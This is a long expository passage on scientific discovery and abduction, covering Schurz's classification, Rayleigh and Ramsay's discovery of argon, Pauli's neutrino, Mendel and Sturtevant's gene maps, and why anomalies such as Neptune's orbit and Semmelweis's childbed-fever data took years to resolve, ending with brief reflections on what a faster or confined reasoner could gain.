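Some abductions conclude only that something exists. In a *first-order existential abduction*, the reasoner knows a law of the form "if any y stands in relation R to x, then x has property H", observes that a has H, and concludes that some y stands in R to a. For example, people who walk on wet sand leave footprints, and here are footprints, so somebody walked here. The conclusion introduces a new individual but describes it in terms the reasoner already has. The inference to Neptune fits this pattern, with the law of gravity in place of the law about footprints.

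In a *second-order existential abduction*, the reasoner infers a property or kind of thing they had no term for, along with laws about what it does. (Logicians call a statement second-order when it says "there is a property" instead of "there is an individual".) The evidence is usually a regularity, not a single fact. The new kind may resemble an old one, as when people explained sound as waves in air by analogy with waves in water. In a *common-cause abduction*, the reasoner proposes one hidden cause for several regularities that go together, and the cause need not resemble anything known.

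Hidden causes are easy to invent. In a play by Molière, a medical candidate explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Schurz therefore requires a posited cause to unify several independent regularities and to have consequences that people can test apart from those regularities. The dormitive virtue explains only one effect, and the only way to detect it is to watch somebody fall asleep. The category "metal" meets these requirements better. Substances that shine also tend to conduct heat and electricity, bend without breaking and melt into a shiny liquid. A common inner structure explains the correlations between all ten pairs of these five properties, and chemists can also look for the structure itself.

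Schurz places belief in an external world in the same family of inferences. Someone who sees the edge of a table and reaches for it feels an edge in the same place. The visual experience alone doesn't explain why touch agrees with it, but a table that causes both experiences would, and it would also have a far side that the person could walk round and see. If Schurz is right, everyone has already inferred an external world from regularities in a stream of data. A confined system would be trying to do something similar, but with a single channel it might have only one regularity to explain, like the candidate asked why opium causes sleep.

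### Argon

In 1892 the English physicist Lord Rayleigh measured the density of nitrogen and got two different answers. In *Density of Nitrogen*, a letter to *Nature*, he asked chemists what could be wrong. He had made nitrogen from air in two ways. In one, he passed the air over red-hot copper, which takes up the oxygen. In the other, he first bubbled the air through ammonia, so that hydrogen from the ammonia combined with the oxygen to form water. The gas from the ammonia method was lighter by one part in a thousand, a difference much larger than the error in his weighings.

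In *Argon*, an 1895 lecture, Rayleigh recalled that he had at first regarded the discrepancy "only with disgust and impatience". He then tried to enlarge it. About a seventh of the nitrogen in the lighter gas came from ammonia and the rest from air, so he replaced the air with pure oxygen, which left ammonia as the only source of nitrogen. The difference grew to half a per cent. He told his audience that the natural instinct is to get rid of a small discrepancy, but that "what one ought to do is to magnify" it.

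He then made nitrogen from other compounds. These are the weights, in grams, of the gas that filled his glass globe under standard conditions:

| Nitrogen from air | | Nitrogen from compounds | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen removed with hot copper | 2.3103 | Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| With hot iron | 2.3100 | Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| With ferrous hydrate | 2.3102 | Ammonium nitrite, purified hot | 2.2987 |
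| | | Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |
| | | Urea | 2.2985 |
| **Mean** | **2.3102** | **Mean** | **2.2990** |

The means differ by 11 milligrams. The individual weighings in Rayleigh's 1894 paper, *On an Anomaly Encountered in Determinations of the Density of Nitrogen Gas*, show that this is large compared with the variation between samples. Four samples from air, made with hot iron, agreed to within 0.3 milligrams. Four from nitric oxide spread over 3.7 milligrams, but the heaviest was 8 milligrams lighter than the lightest of the four from air. The first gas he got from urea smelled like a dead rat, attacked the mercury in his pump, and weighed more than nitrogen from air. Another urea sample came out 36 milligrams too heavy. He left both out of the average, though the reason for excluding the second is less obvious.

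Rayleigh first tested the mundane explanations. Leftover oxygen could make the nitrogen from air too heavy, but about a sixth of the air's original oxygen would have had to remain, and three different ways of removing oxygen gave the same weight. Hydrogen could make the other gas too light. To test this, he added hydrogen to nitrogen from air, enough to cut its weight by 4 per cent if it stayed there, and then purified the gas as usual. The weight came out the same, so his purification removed hydrogen.

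For a while he leaned towards the explanation that nitrogen from compounds had partly split into single atoms. Chemists told him that such atoms would soon recombine. He stored some of the light gas for eight months, but it was no heavier when he weighed it again. An electric discharge did not change either gas.

That left the possibility that one of the two gases was a mixture. If the nitrogen from compounds were the mixture, there would have to be two kinds of nitric acid, which careful measurements of atomic weights made hard to believe. So the air was the likelier place to look. The amount of unknown gas required was small. If D is the density of pure nitrogen, D′ that of the nitrogen from air and d that of the unknown gas, its share of the volume is

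a = (D′ − D) / (d − D).

To explain why nitrogen from air was denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds, an unknown gas twice as dense as nitrogen would have to make up half a per cent of the volume, and one that was one and a half times as dense would have to make up one per cent. Rayleigh and Ramsay (1895) admitted in *Argon, a New Constituent of the Atmosphere* that it still seemed improbable that a gas "surrounding us on all sides" could have gone unnoticed. Henry Cavendish had left a small unexplained bubble of the gas in a tube in 1785.

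Rayleigh isolated the gas by burning the nitrogen away with oxygen in an electric arc, and the chemist William Ramsay did it by absorbing the nitrogen in red-hot magnesium. Each was left with about one per cent of the original volume. The two residues had nearly the same density, about 20 times that of hydrogen, and William Crookes found the same lines in their spectra, including two red ones that belonged to no known substance. By the formula, a gas of that density would make up about 1.2 per cent of the nitrogen from air, which is close to the modern figure.

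They also tested for the new gas by methods that did not involve removing nitrogen. They drew air through a row of eight clay tobacco pipes, whose porous walls leak light gases faster than heavy ones, and kept the small part that did not leak out. The nitrogen they prepared from it was heavier than usual. The new gas was also about two and a half times as soluble in water as nitrogen, so air dissolved in rain water should contain more of it than ordinary air does. Nitrogen prepared from that dissolved air was 24 milligrams heavier than nitrogen from compounds, while nitrogen from ordinary air was 11 milligrams heavier. They expected gas from the hot spring at Bath to be rich in argon, but it contained only about half as much as air does. They learned something about the spring from this result, but it did not cast doubt on the existence of argon.

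The strangest result came from the speed of sound. Gases have two specific heats, one at constant pressure and one at constant volume, and their ratio γ determines how fast sound travels at a given pressure and density. The fraction of the molecules' energy that is in movement from place to place, rather than rotation or vibration, is 3(γ − 1)/2. For oxygen and nitrogen, whose molecules have two atoms, γ is 1.4 and the fraction is 0.6. Ramsay rubbed a glass rod to sound a very high note in a narrow tube and measured the spacing of the heaps that the sound made in a fine powder. Half a wavelength was 19.6 millimetres in air and 18.1 in argon. Combined with argon's density, these measurements give a γ of 1.64 and a fraction of 0.97. Nearly all the energy was in movement from place to place, so argon's molecules were almost certainly single atoms.

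This was awkward, and Rayleigh told his lecture audience that all he and Ramsay could do was "apologise for ourselves and for the gas". A gas 20 times as dense as hydrogen has a molecular weight of 40. If argon had two atoms per molecule, its atomic weight would be 20, and it would fit into the periodic table between fluorine (19) and sodium (23), where Rayleigh and Ramsay had long expected it. With one atom per molecule, its atomic weight was 40, and potassium (39.1) and calcium (40.0) already occupied that part of the table. Some chemists preferred to think that argon was a three-atom form of nitrogen, N₃, but N₃ would have a density of 21, and Ramsay could not get his samples above 20.

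The concept of argon was hardly new at first. In 1894 Rayleigh needed only the idea of a gas heavier than nitrogen that survives the usual purification, so the inference looked much like the one to Neptune, which added a new individual to a familiar kind. It became the discovery of a new kind because people went on measuring. They found that the gas would not react with anything and had no place among the elements. Ramsay found helium on Earth in 1895, he and Morris Travers found neon, krypton and xenon in 1898, and chemists gave the family its own column in the periodic table.

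Argon also fits badly with Schurz's condition that the causes in this part of his classification be unobservable. Pfister objects that whether people can observe a thing affects how they check the hypothesis but not how they infer it. Rayleigh's reasoning in the spring of 1894 would have been the same if nobody had ever isolated the gas.

### The neutrino

Some radioactive nuclei emit alpha particles at a few definite energies, as expected if a nucleus of fixed energy turns into another of fixed energy and the particle carries off the difference. But in 1914 James Chadwick found that in beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron, the electrons come out with every energy from almost zero up to a maximum.

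Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist working in Berlin, thought that the electrons all started with the same energy and that most of them lost some of it on the way out. Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this at Cambridge in 1927. Their source was radium E, now called bismuth-210, whose electrons have a maximum energy of just over a million electronvolts and an average of about 390,000. They put it in a calorimeter, which measures heat, with walls thick enough to stop every electron. The calorimeter would record about a million electronvolts per decay if every electron started with the maximum, because any energy lost inside the apparatus would still show up as heat. If the electrons left the nucleus with different energies, it would record the average of about 390,000.

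It recorded 350,000, give or take 40,000. Meitner did not like the result and repeated the experiment with Wilhelm Orthmann. In 1930 they reported 337,000. They also looked for gamma rays that might have carried the rest of the energy out through the walls, and found none. On average, two-thirds of the expected energy was missing.

Niels Bohr suggested that energy is conserved only on average over many beta decays, not in each one. He had proposed a similar idea about the interaction of light with atoms in 1924, and experiments had refuted it within a year. But Bohr pointed out that physicists had no evidence for conservation of energy inside nuclei, where nobody had tested it.

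Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle instead. In a letter to a meeting of physicists in Tübingen on 4 December 1930, he suggested that nuclei contain light, electrically neutral particles and emit one with each electron. He called the idea a "desperate remedy" and did not yet dare to publish it. The two particles share the available energy in varying proportions, and the calorimeter does not measure the neutral particle's share because that particle passes through the walls. Pauli gave it a spin of ½, like the electron's, and a mass no more than a hundredth of the proton's.

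Pauli also wanted to explain a second anomaly, the spin of the nitrogen nucleus. Physicists then believed that nuclei consisted of protons and electrons. On that view, a nitrogen nucleus has 14 protons and 7 electrons. Each of these 21 particles has a spin of ½, and an odd number of halves cannot add up to a whole number. Yet the spectrum of nitrogen showed that its nucleus has a whole-number spin. An odd number of Pauli's neutral particles in the nucleus would have made the total spin a whole number. One posit would then have explained two unrelated regularities, which is what Schurz asks for.

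But the two anomalies had different causes. In 1932 Chadwick discovered the neutron, a neutral particle about as heavy as the proton. A nitrogen nucleus has 7 protons and 7 neutrons, 14 particles in all, so its spin is a whole number without Pauli's particle. Explaining the missing energy in beta decay still required his light particle. Pauli was right that the particle existed but wrong that it explained both anomalies. Unification was therefore a poor guide here, and Schurz's other requirement, the separate test, was more useful.

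Enrico Fermi gave the idea testable detail in 1934, by which time people were calling the particle the neutrino. In his theory the nucleus does not contain the electron or the neutrino beforehand. A neutron turns into a proton and creates both of them at that moment. If E₀ is the most energy the electron can have, the number of electrons with energy E and momentum p is proportional, apart from a correction for the pull of the nucleus, to

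pE(E₀ − E)².

The squared term comes from counting the ways in which a neutrino of negligible mass can carry off the energy the electron leaves. A heavier neutrino would change the curve near E₀. Fermi concluded from the measured shape that the neutrino's mass was either zero or very small compared with the electron's.

Ellis and Nevill Mott had meanwhile found a way to test Bohr's idea that energy balances only on average. Thorium C, now called bismuth-212, turns into the same kind of lead by two routes, one with a beta decay followed by an alpha decay, and the other with the order reversed. Both routes should therefore release the same total energy. In modern values, and counting each beta decay at its maximum energy, the first route gives 2.25 + 8.95 = 11.20 million electronvolts. The second gives 6.21 + 5.00 = 11.21, including gamma rays. If energy balanced only on average, the sums should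 have agreed when average beta energies were used instead, and they do not.

That removed one version of Bohr's proposal. A defender could still have said that energy vanishes in beta decay, up to a fixed limit, without anything carrying it away. To rule that out, physicists had to observe the particle having some other effect. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1934 that a neutrino could cross about 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid matter, roughly a thousand light years, and concluded that nobody would ever observe one. In 1942 James Allen got indirect evidence from beryllium-7, which decays by absorbing one of its own electrons and emitting only a neutrino. The nucleus recoiled with roughly the energy expected if a neutrino had flown off in the opposite direction.

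Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos in 1956 by placing a detector near a very strong source, a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. Strictly, a reactor emits antineutrinos. Very rarely, one of them strikes a proton and produces a neutron and a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. The positron and an electron annihilate almost at once, producing two gamma rays. A few microseconds later, cadmium dissolved in the detector's water absorbs the neutron and gives off more gamma rays. Cowan and Reines looked for these pairs of gamma-ray bursts and saw about three pairs an hour, a rate that depended on whether the reactor was running.

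Pauli's particle was a more novel kind of thing than Rayleigh's gas, since physicists in 1930 knew only the electron, the proton and the photon. But he described it entirely with quantities they already used for other particles (charge, mass, spin and penetrating power), although its values were unusual.

### The gene

Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants with round seeds and plants with wrinkled ones, and every seed in the next generation was round. He let the plants grown from those seeds fertilise themselves, and wrinkled seeds came back. In his 1866 paper he reported 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. If parents' traits blended like paint, as many people supposed, the wrinkled form should not have returned intact.

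Mendel proposed that a plant carries two elements for each trait and passes on one of them at random. A seed is wrinkled only if it gets two wrinkled elements, which happens a quarter of the time. If this is right, two-thirds of the round seeds should also carry a wrinkled element, though nobody can tell which ones by looking at them. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds. Of these, 372 produced both kinds of seed and 193 produced only round ones, a ratio of 1.93 to 1.

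He also followed two traits at once and found that they sorted independently. Among 556 seeds, he counted 315 round and yellow, 108 round and green, 101 wrinkled and yellow, and 32 wrinkled and green, close to the 9 : 3 : 3 : 1 ratio that independence implies. But not all traits sort independently. According to the National Academies Press memoir *Alfred Henry Sturtevant*, breeders found a growing number of exceptions between 1900 and 1909, in which pairs of traits tended to stay together.

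William Bateson, who did much to make Mendel's work known in Britain, thought that some types of germ cell multiplied more than others after the elements had separated. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who bred fruit flies at Columbia University, proposed instead that such elements, by now called genes, sit on the same chromosome. Chromosomes sometimes exchange pieces when germ cells form, and Morgan reasoned that this would separate two genes more often if they were farther apart. Caltech's *The First Genetic-Linkage Map* notes that biologists had been able to see chromosomes in dividing cells since the 1880s but had not been sure that they did anything.

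Alfred Sturtevant was a student in Morgan's laboratory. He realised that if Morgan was right, the frequencies of new combinations should work as distances, and distances along a line obey strict rules. He went home and drew the first map overnight, "to the neglect of my undergraduate homework", as a Macmillan genetics textbook quotes him. He published it in 1913. The main figures behind it are these:

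| Pair of traits | Flies with a new combination | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow body, white eyes | 214 of 21,736 | 1.0 |
| White eyes, vermilion eyes | 471 of 1,584 | 29.7 |
| Yellow body, vermilion eyes | 1,464 of 4,551 | 32.2 |
| Vermilion eyes, miniature wings | 17 of 573 | 3.0 |
| White eyes, miniature wings | 2,062 of 6,116 | 33.7 |
| Vermilion eyes, rudimentary wings | 109 of 405 | 26.9 |
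| White eyes, rudimentary wings | 406 of 898 | 45.2 |
| Yellow body, rudimentary wings | 260 of 693 | 37.5 |

With yellow at 0 on the map, white is at 1.0. Vermilion is 29.7 from white and 32.2 from yellow, so white should lie between yellow and vermilion, which puts vermilion at 1.0 + 29.7 = 30.7. (The difference between 29.7 and 32.2 is less than twice its standard error, so on these numbers alone the order of yellow and white is a little doubtful.) Miniature is 3.0 from vermilion. Its distance from white would be 26.7 if it were on the near side of vermilion and 32.7 if it were on the far side. The distance measured in the flies was 33.7, so miniature belongs on the far side, at 30.7 + 3.0 = 33.7 on the map.

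Rudimentary is 26.9 from vermilion, which puts it at either 3.8 or 57.6. At 3.8 it would be close to yellow and white and would rarely form new combinations with them. It often does, so it is at 57.6. Yellow and rudimentary should then form new combinations 57.6 per cent of the time, but the observed figure is only 37.5.

Sturtevant explained this anomaly in the new theory by supposing that chromosomes sometimes exchange pieces at two places between a pair of distant genes. The second exchange restores the original combination, so both exchanges go uncounted. This explanation can be tested, because a cross that also follows a third gene between the two makes the double exchanges visible. Among 10,495 flies that Sturtevant scored for yellow, white and miniature, nine had exchanges on both sides of white. They were the rarest class, as expected if white is the middle gene, which also settles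 the doubt about the order. If exchanges at the two places were independent, there should have been about 23 such flies. Sturtevant noticed the shortage, and geneticists now call the effect interference.

Geneticists inferred all of this without seeing a gene, and separate evidence came from the cells. Morgan and Bridges (1916) reported in *Sex-Linked Inheritance in Drosophila* that more than a hundred inherited characters of the fly fell into four linked groups, the same number as its pairs of chromosomes. In 1933 Theophilus Painter began matching the genetic maps with visible bands on the giant chromosomes in the flies' salivary glands. The order agreed, but the spacing differed because exchanges are more frequent in some stretches than in others.

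The gene is the best of the three examples of a common-cause abduction. Mendel described his elements only by what they do, and Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined the word "gene" in 1909, wanted it to imply nothing about what genes are made of. For decades geneticists characterized a gene only by its role in the ratios of traits among offspring and, after Sturtevant, by its position on a linear map.

### Whether creative abduction is only recombination

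A sceptic can argue that nobody in these cases created a concept, only recombined existing ones: argon is a gas, the neutrino is a particle, and Sturtevant's genes are points on a line. If creative abduction is only recombination, it is selective abduction from a longer list of hypotheses.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who named abduction, conceded the premise. In a passage that Pfister quotes, he compares the new idea to a flash but says that "the different elements of the hypothesis were in our minds before", and that the new part is the thought of combining them. Even his formula for abduction seems to support the sceptic. It reads: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have had it before drawing the conclusion. Pfister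 reports a reply from the philosopher Douglas Anderson, who reads the formula as giving the logical order of the steps, not their order in time. Somebody can think of A and see that it would explain C in the same instant. This reading defends the formula but doesn't explain where A came from.

Combining the old concepts changed them. In 1894 the concept of an element included forming compounds and having a place in the periodic table. Argon did neither, so chemists had to loosen the concept and enlarge the table. In 1930 physicists assumed that whatever came out of a nucleus had been inside it, and Pauli's letter still put his particle there. Fermi dropped that assumption. For the gene, the rule that distances add up came from geometry, but nobody could have derived a prediction about fruit flies from geometry alone or from Mendel's ratios alone.

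The sceptic seems right that every ingredient had a precedent somewhere. Fermi, for example, modelled his theory on the known fact that an atom creates light when it emits it, rather than keeping it in store. But it doesn't follow that the scientists were choosing from a ready-made list. A thousand concepts can be combined in threes in more than 160 million ways, and nobody went through them. Peirce thought that people hit on good hypotheses far too quickly for blind search, and he credited an instinct for guessing right. Schurz gives more of the credit to background knowledge, and the cases support him, because the failed explanations had already specified most of the properties of the new thing. By the time Rayleigh had ruled out oxygen, hydrogen and split molecules, the unknown gas had to be heavier than nitrogen, unaffected by red-hot copper and iron, and present at around one per cent.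 Pauli's particle had to be neutral, light and very penetrating, or somebody would already have noticed it.

That kind of specification helps only a reasoner who has the terms to write it in. Without the concept of a mixture, Rayleigh would still have found the 11-milligram difference, but he could have added it to his tables as a correction, as Brown did with the Moon. How a term for something wholly unfamiliar could acquire a meaning is a harder problem, and nobody had to solve it in these three cases. Borrowing existing concepts also didn't favour the true hypotheses, since the false ones were built the same way. The idea of split nitrogen molecules came from ordinary chemistry, and N₃ was modelled on ozone, which has three oxygen atoms per molecule. Rayleigh gave up the first idea after leaving a globe of gas alone for eight months. Ramsay's samples never quite reached a density of 20,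 which counted against the second.

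## Why some of these inferences took decades

Lord Rayleigh went from a puzzling density measurement to a new gas in only two years, but Henry Cavendish had produced a bubble of the same gas 107 years before Rayleigh started. The table gives dates for the main episodes discussed so far and for two others, childbed fever and continental drift.

| | First record of the anomaly | First correct posit | Direct confirmation |
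|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 1821 | 1821 as a suspicion, 1845–46 with a position | 1846 |
| Mercury's orbit | 1859 | 1915 | 1919, when astronomers measured the Sun bending starlight |
| Argon | 1785 (bubble), 1892 (density) | 1894 | 1894 |
| Neutrino | 1914 | 1930 | 1956 |
| Gene | 1866 | 1866 | 1933 |
| Childbed fever | 1841 | 1847 | Late 1870s |
| Continental drift | About 1800 | About 1800 as a suggestion, 1912 in detail | Mid-1960s |

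Some of these dates are debatable, and argon has two possible starting points. The delays can have four causes: waiting for data precise enough to decide the matter, for a theory that makes an observation look anomalous, for somebody to think of the answer, or for other people to examine the evidence and accept it.

### Waiting for an instrument

From the early seventeenth century, anyone with a map of the Atlantic could have noticed that South America and Africa fit together. In *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, Lightman and Gingerich list several people who correctly inferred that the two had once been joined. Alexander von Humboldt suggested it around 1800, Antonio Snider-Pellegrini added fossil evidence half a century later, and Osmond Fisher proposed a mechanism in 1881. Most geologists ignored all three, and then argued for fifty years about the detailed case that Alfred Wegener made in 1912.

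The idea of continental drift was available long before geologists accepted it. They were persuaded by the striped magnetism of the sea floor, which nobody could have found without taking magnetometers back and forth across an ocean. Lightman and Gingerich also blame the lack of a convincing mechanism. But by their dates, the magnetic evidence became convincing in the mid-1960s, a few years before plate tectonics supplied the mechanism, so the data may have mattered more.

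The neutrino is a clearer case. Wolfgang Pauli proposed it three years after the decisive heat measurement, and physicists then waited 26 years for a strong enough source and a sensitive enough detector to detect a few neutrinos an hour.

### A bubble that contradicted nothing

In *Experiments on Air* (1785), Cavendish already suspected that nitrogen, which he called phlogisticated air, might be "many different substances confounded together by us". To find out, he mixed air with extra oxygen in a narrow glass tube and passed electric sparks through it. The nitrogen and oxygen combined, and an alkaline liquid absorbed the product. After he removed the leftover oxygen, one small bubble remained. From its size, he concluded that any other substance made up no more than 1/120 of the nitrogen. The true figure is about 1/85, so his limit was slightly too low.

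Cavendish had asked whether the nitrogen in air was all one substance, and the bubble left in his tube was mostly argon, but it did not contradict anything he believed. It was under one per cent of the nitrogen, and could have been something the sparks had failed to convert. He could report only that nitrogen was not much less dense than ordinary air. By the 1890s chemists took it for granted that pure nitrogen weighs the same whatever its source. Rayleigh could also weigh it to within one part in several thousand, so a difference of 11 milligrams between nitrogen from air and nitrogen from compounds now counted as an anomaly.

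Better equipment helped too. Cavendish's sparks took days and weeks to consume a little air. Rayleigh ran an electric arc off the public supply, and it consumed seven litres of mixed gas an hour. He needed that speed because he had to burn away about a hundred litres of nitrogen to get a litre of argon.

Lightman and Gingerich argue that people recognise some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. In Ptolemy's astronomy, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels round the Earth. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always come closest to the Earth when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Nothing in the geometry requires this, so Ptolemy had to choose their speeds to make it happen. For 1,400 years astronomers seem to have found nothing odd in that. Gemma Frisius was the first to object, a generation after Copernicus, whose system had already explained the coincidence.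 In that system, each of these planets is closest to the Earth when the Earth passes between it and the Sun, which is also when it appears opposite the Sun.

Hindsight can also lead scientists to treat something as an anomaly when it never needed explaining. Another of Lightman and Gingerich's examples is the balance between gravity and expansion in the early universe, which had to be exact to about one part in 10⁵⁹ to produce the universe astronomers see. Many cosmologists began to take this problem seriously only after 1981, when Alan Guth proposed a process that would produce the balance. Margaret Geller was unconvinced, and said the problem had always seemed to her "like an argument of religion rather than an argument of science".

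### Seeing Neptune without recognising it

Galileo recorded Neptune in December 1612 and again in January 1613, when it passed close to Jupiter, whose moons he was charting. On 28 January he wrote that the distance between it and a neighbouring star had changed since the night before, but he took both for stars. The physicist David Jamieson suggested in 2009 that Galileo may have suspected a planet, but APS News' *September 23, 1846* (2020) notes that there is no record of his following it up.

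Galileo's entries then went unnoticed for more than 360 years. In 1979 Charles Kowal, who was looking for old positions of Neptune, read a magazine article that listed dates when one planet had passed in front of another. Jupiter had passed in front of Neptune in January 1613, and Kowal realised that Galileo was the only person watching Jupiter then.

Michel Lalande came closer in Paris in 1795. On 8 and 10 May he timed Neptune and a nearby star as they crossed his field of view, and their order had reversed between the two nights. Standish (2002), in *Early Observations and Modern Ephemerides*, found notes in the margin of the observing book that explain the difference as a mix-up in writing down the figures. The data were good enough, and whoever wrote the notes had spotted the discrepancy but did not think of a planet. Galileo had a better excuse, since nobody in recorded history had yet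 discovered a planet, whereas William Herschel had found Uranus 14 years before Lalande's observations.

James Challis recorded Neptune at Cambridge on 4 and 12 August 1846, according to MacTutor, but missed it because he didn't finish comparing his observations. He had been told what to look for and roughly where. He checked the first 39 stars from 12 August against his list from 30 July, found them all there, and stopped. Neptune was further down the August list and missing from the July one. In Berlin, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest compared the sky with a newly printed star map and found Neptune in about an hour.

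### Two maternity clinics in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in one and midwives in the other, and the day of the week decided which of them admitted a woman. Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran (2025), in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, and Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, give these figures for deaths, most of them from childbed fever:

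| | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 (hand-washing from mid-May) | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

Ignaz Semmelweis became an assistant in the doctors' clinic in July 1846 and began ruling out explanations. He had women give birth on their sides, as they did in the midwives' clinic, and asked the priest to stop ringing a bell on his way to the dying. Neither change made a difference. Then in March 1847 the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died after a scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same signs as the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors, who did autopsies while the midwives did not, were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the autopsy room to the patients. He made everyone in the doctors' clinic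 wash in a chlorine solution.

Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated Semmelweis's data month by month. Deaths fell from 11.3% of admissions in the six years before November 1846 to 2.0% in the 21 months after handwashing began. An accidental experiment supports the same conclusion. From November 1846 to March 1847, another assistant, who rarely took part in autopsies, replaced Semmelweis, and the rate was 4.9%. In April, after Semmelweis had returned but before handwashing began, it was 18.3%.

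The evidence Semmelweis's colleagues first saw was much weaker. His friend Ferdinand von Hebra published early results in December 1847. In the last seven months of that year, the average death rate in the doctors' clinic was 3.04%, still three times the midwives' rate. This was partly because one patient's infected tumour had contaminated doctors who did not yet wash between patients. The rate for the five months before washing seemed to be only 5.6%, but Lynøe and colleagues trace that figure to a probable misprint of 912 births for 312 and put the true rate at 7.8%. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, attributed the fall to natural variation, and a Copenhagen professor called it statistical fluctuation.

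They had some reason for this. In 1841 the monthly rate had ranged from under 1% to over 22%, and in 1847 the midwives' rate also fell by almost two-thirds, although Semmelweis had changed nothing there. The 1848 figures were a good answer, but he did not publish them until 1861, and he declined an invitation to present his findings to the Vienna Medical Society. Stang and colleagues add that accepting his explanation meant giving up the belief that bad air or atmospheric conditions caused the disease, about thirty years before germ theory offered a replacement.

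Some of the response to Semmelweis was favorable. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a notice in a medical journal in January 1852, called his evidence overwhelming, and Lynøe and colleagues report that many clinics adopted handwashing but rejected his theory. In Vienna his successors kept up the washing only half-heartedly, and in 1854 the death rate in the doctors' clinic reached 9.1%.

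### Kuhn's case for patience

Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), defended scientists' habit of leaving anomalies alone. Every theory has some, and ordinary research eventually resolves most of them. Newton's theory, for example, made the speed of sound about 15 per cent too low. The error went unexplained for over a century, until research on heat, done for other reasons, showed that sound warms the air it compresses. A scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly, Kuhn wrote, "will seldom get significant work done". He compared changing theories to retooling a factory, which should be done only when necessary.

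Anomalies in particle physics often turn out not to be real. Physicists measure how surprising a result is in standard deviations, written σ, and by convention claim a discovery only at 5σ or above, a level that chance alone would reach about three times in ten million. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) notes that several results of 3σ and even 4σ disappeared when more data came in, including a five-quark particle reported in 2003 at 4.6σ and a surplus of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider in 2015 at 3.9σ. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, writes that anomalies attract wide interest and then vanish every year.

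Measurement faults, as well as chance, can produce false anomalies. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, mainly because a cable was badly connected. *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science* (2012) observes that most such anomalies turn out to come from measurement faults that people had underestimated.

Old records can contain invented data. Standish examined star timings that Abram Robertson made at Oxford in 1811, as each star crossed five wires in his telescope. For a month, the sum of the first and fifth times always exactly equaled the sum of the second and fourth, and that sum was exactly twice the third. Robertson's timings were uncertain by more than half a second, so he must have invented some of the numbers.

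Patience with anomalies also leads people to ignore correct answers that come too early. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre about eighteen centuries before Copernicus. In the seventeenth century, Jean Rey, Robert Hooke and John Mayow each proposed that burning takes something from the air, but few listened until Antoine Lavoisier took up the subject in the 1770s. Kuhn thought that people had been reasonable to ignore Aristarchus, because his system met no need that astronomers had at the time. He also admitted that there is probably no general way to tell which anomalies deserve attention.

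A small calculation shows when patience pays. Suppose that one anomaly in 50 is real, that chasing one to the end costs one unit of effort, and that a real discovery is worth V units. Chasing all 50 at once costs 50, so it pays only if V is more than 50. Now suppose that scientists wait for a second measurement, which costs 0.05 units per anomaly and eliminates nine in ten of the false ones but none of the real ones. The measurements cost 2.5 units. On average 5.9 anomalies survive, one of them real, and chasing those brings the total to 8.4. If the delay costs a fraction d of the discovery's value, the two policies yield

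V − 50 for chasing at once, and (1 − d)V − 8.4 for waiting.

Waiting is better whenever dV is less than 41.6. If a discovery is worth 100 units, chasing everything immediately is better only if the delay would reduce its value by more than about 42 per cent. If it is worth 1,000, a loss of just over 4 per cent is enough.

The calculation is very different when acting costs little. If the doctors' clinic had matched the midwives' death rate in 1846, about 347 fewer women would have died. Even if the theory had only a 1 in 50 chance of being right, hand-washing would have saved an expected seven lives a year for the price of some chlorinated lime. Klein could reasonably have doubted the theory and still required hand-washing.

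### What a faster reasoner would gain

A reasoner that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could think through nearly every anomaly it found, because each would take very little time. But thinking only produces candidate explanations. Physicists wrote roughly 500 papers on the new particle that the 2015 photon pairs seemed to indicate, but it took more collisions to settle the question.

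Faster thinking would have done little to bring forward the discovery of the neutrino. The idea came quickly, and the other delays were due to having to build a calorimeter, a reactor and a detector. The same is true of much of the century it took to discover argon, since Cavendish had already asked the right question. A reasoner that can act on the world might shorten such delays by designing better equipment or running many experiments at once. A confined system has only the data its overseers let through, although some writers think enough intelligence could make up for much of what is missing.

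Neptune's discovery was delayed partly by missing data and partly by how slowly people worked on the problem. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, and the most useful clue, the reversal of Neptune's pull on it around 1822, could not be observed any earlier. After about 1830, the delay came mostly from neglect and the time the calculations took. John Couch Adams worked on the problem only in his vacations, and Astronomy's *Finding Neptune* (2022) describes thousands of scraps of paper covered with Urbain Le Verrier's calculations. A fast and attentive reasoner might have saved ten or fifteen years, though a shorter record would have made the prediction less accurate. With Lalande's observing book, it could have suspected a moving body, but it would have needed another observation to rule out a copying error.

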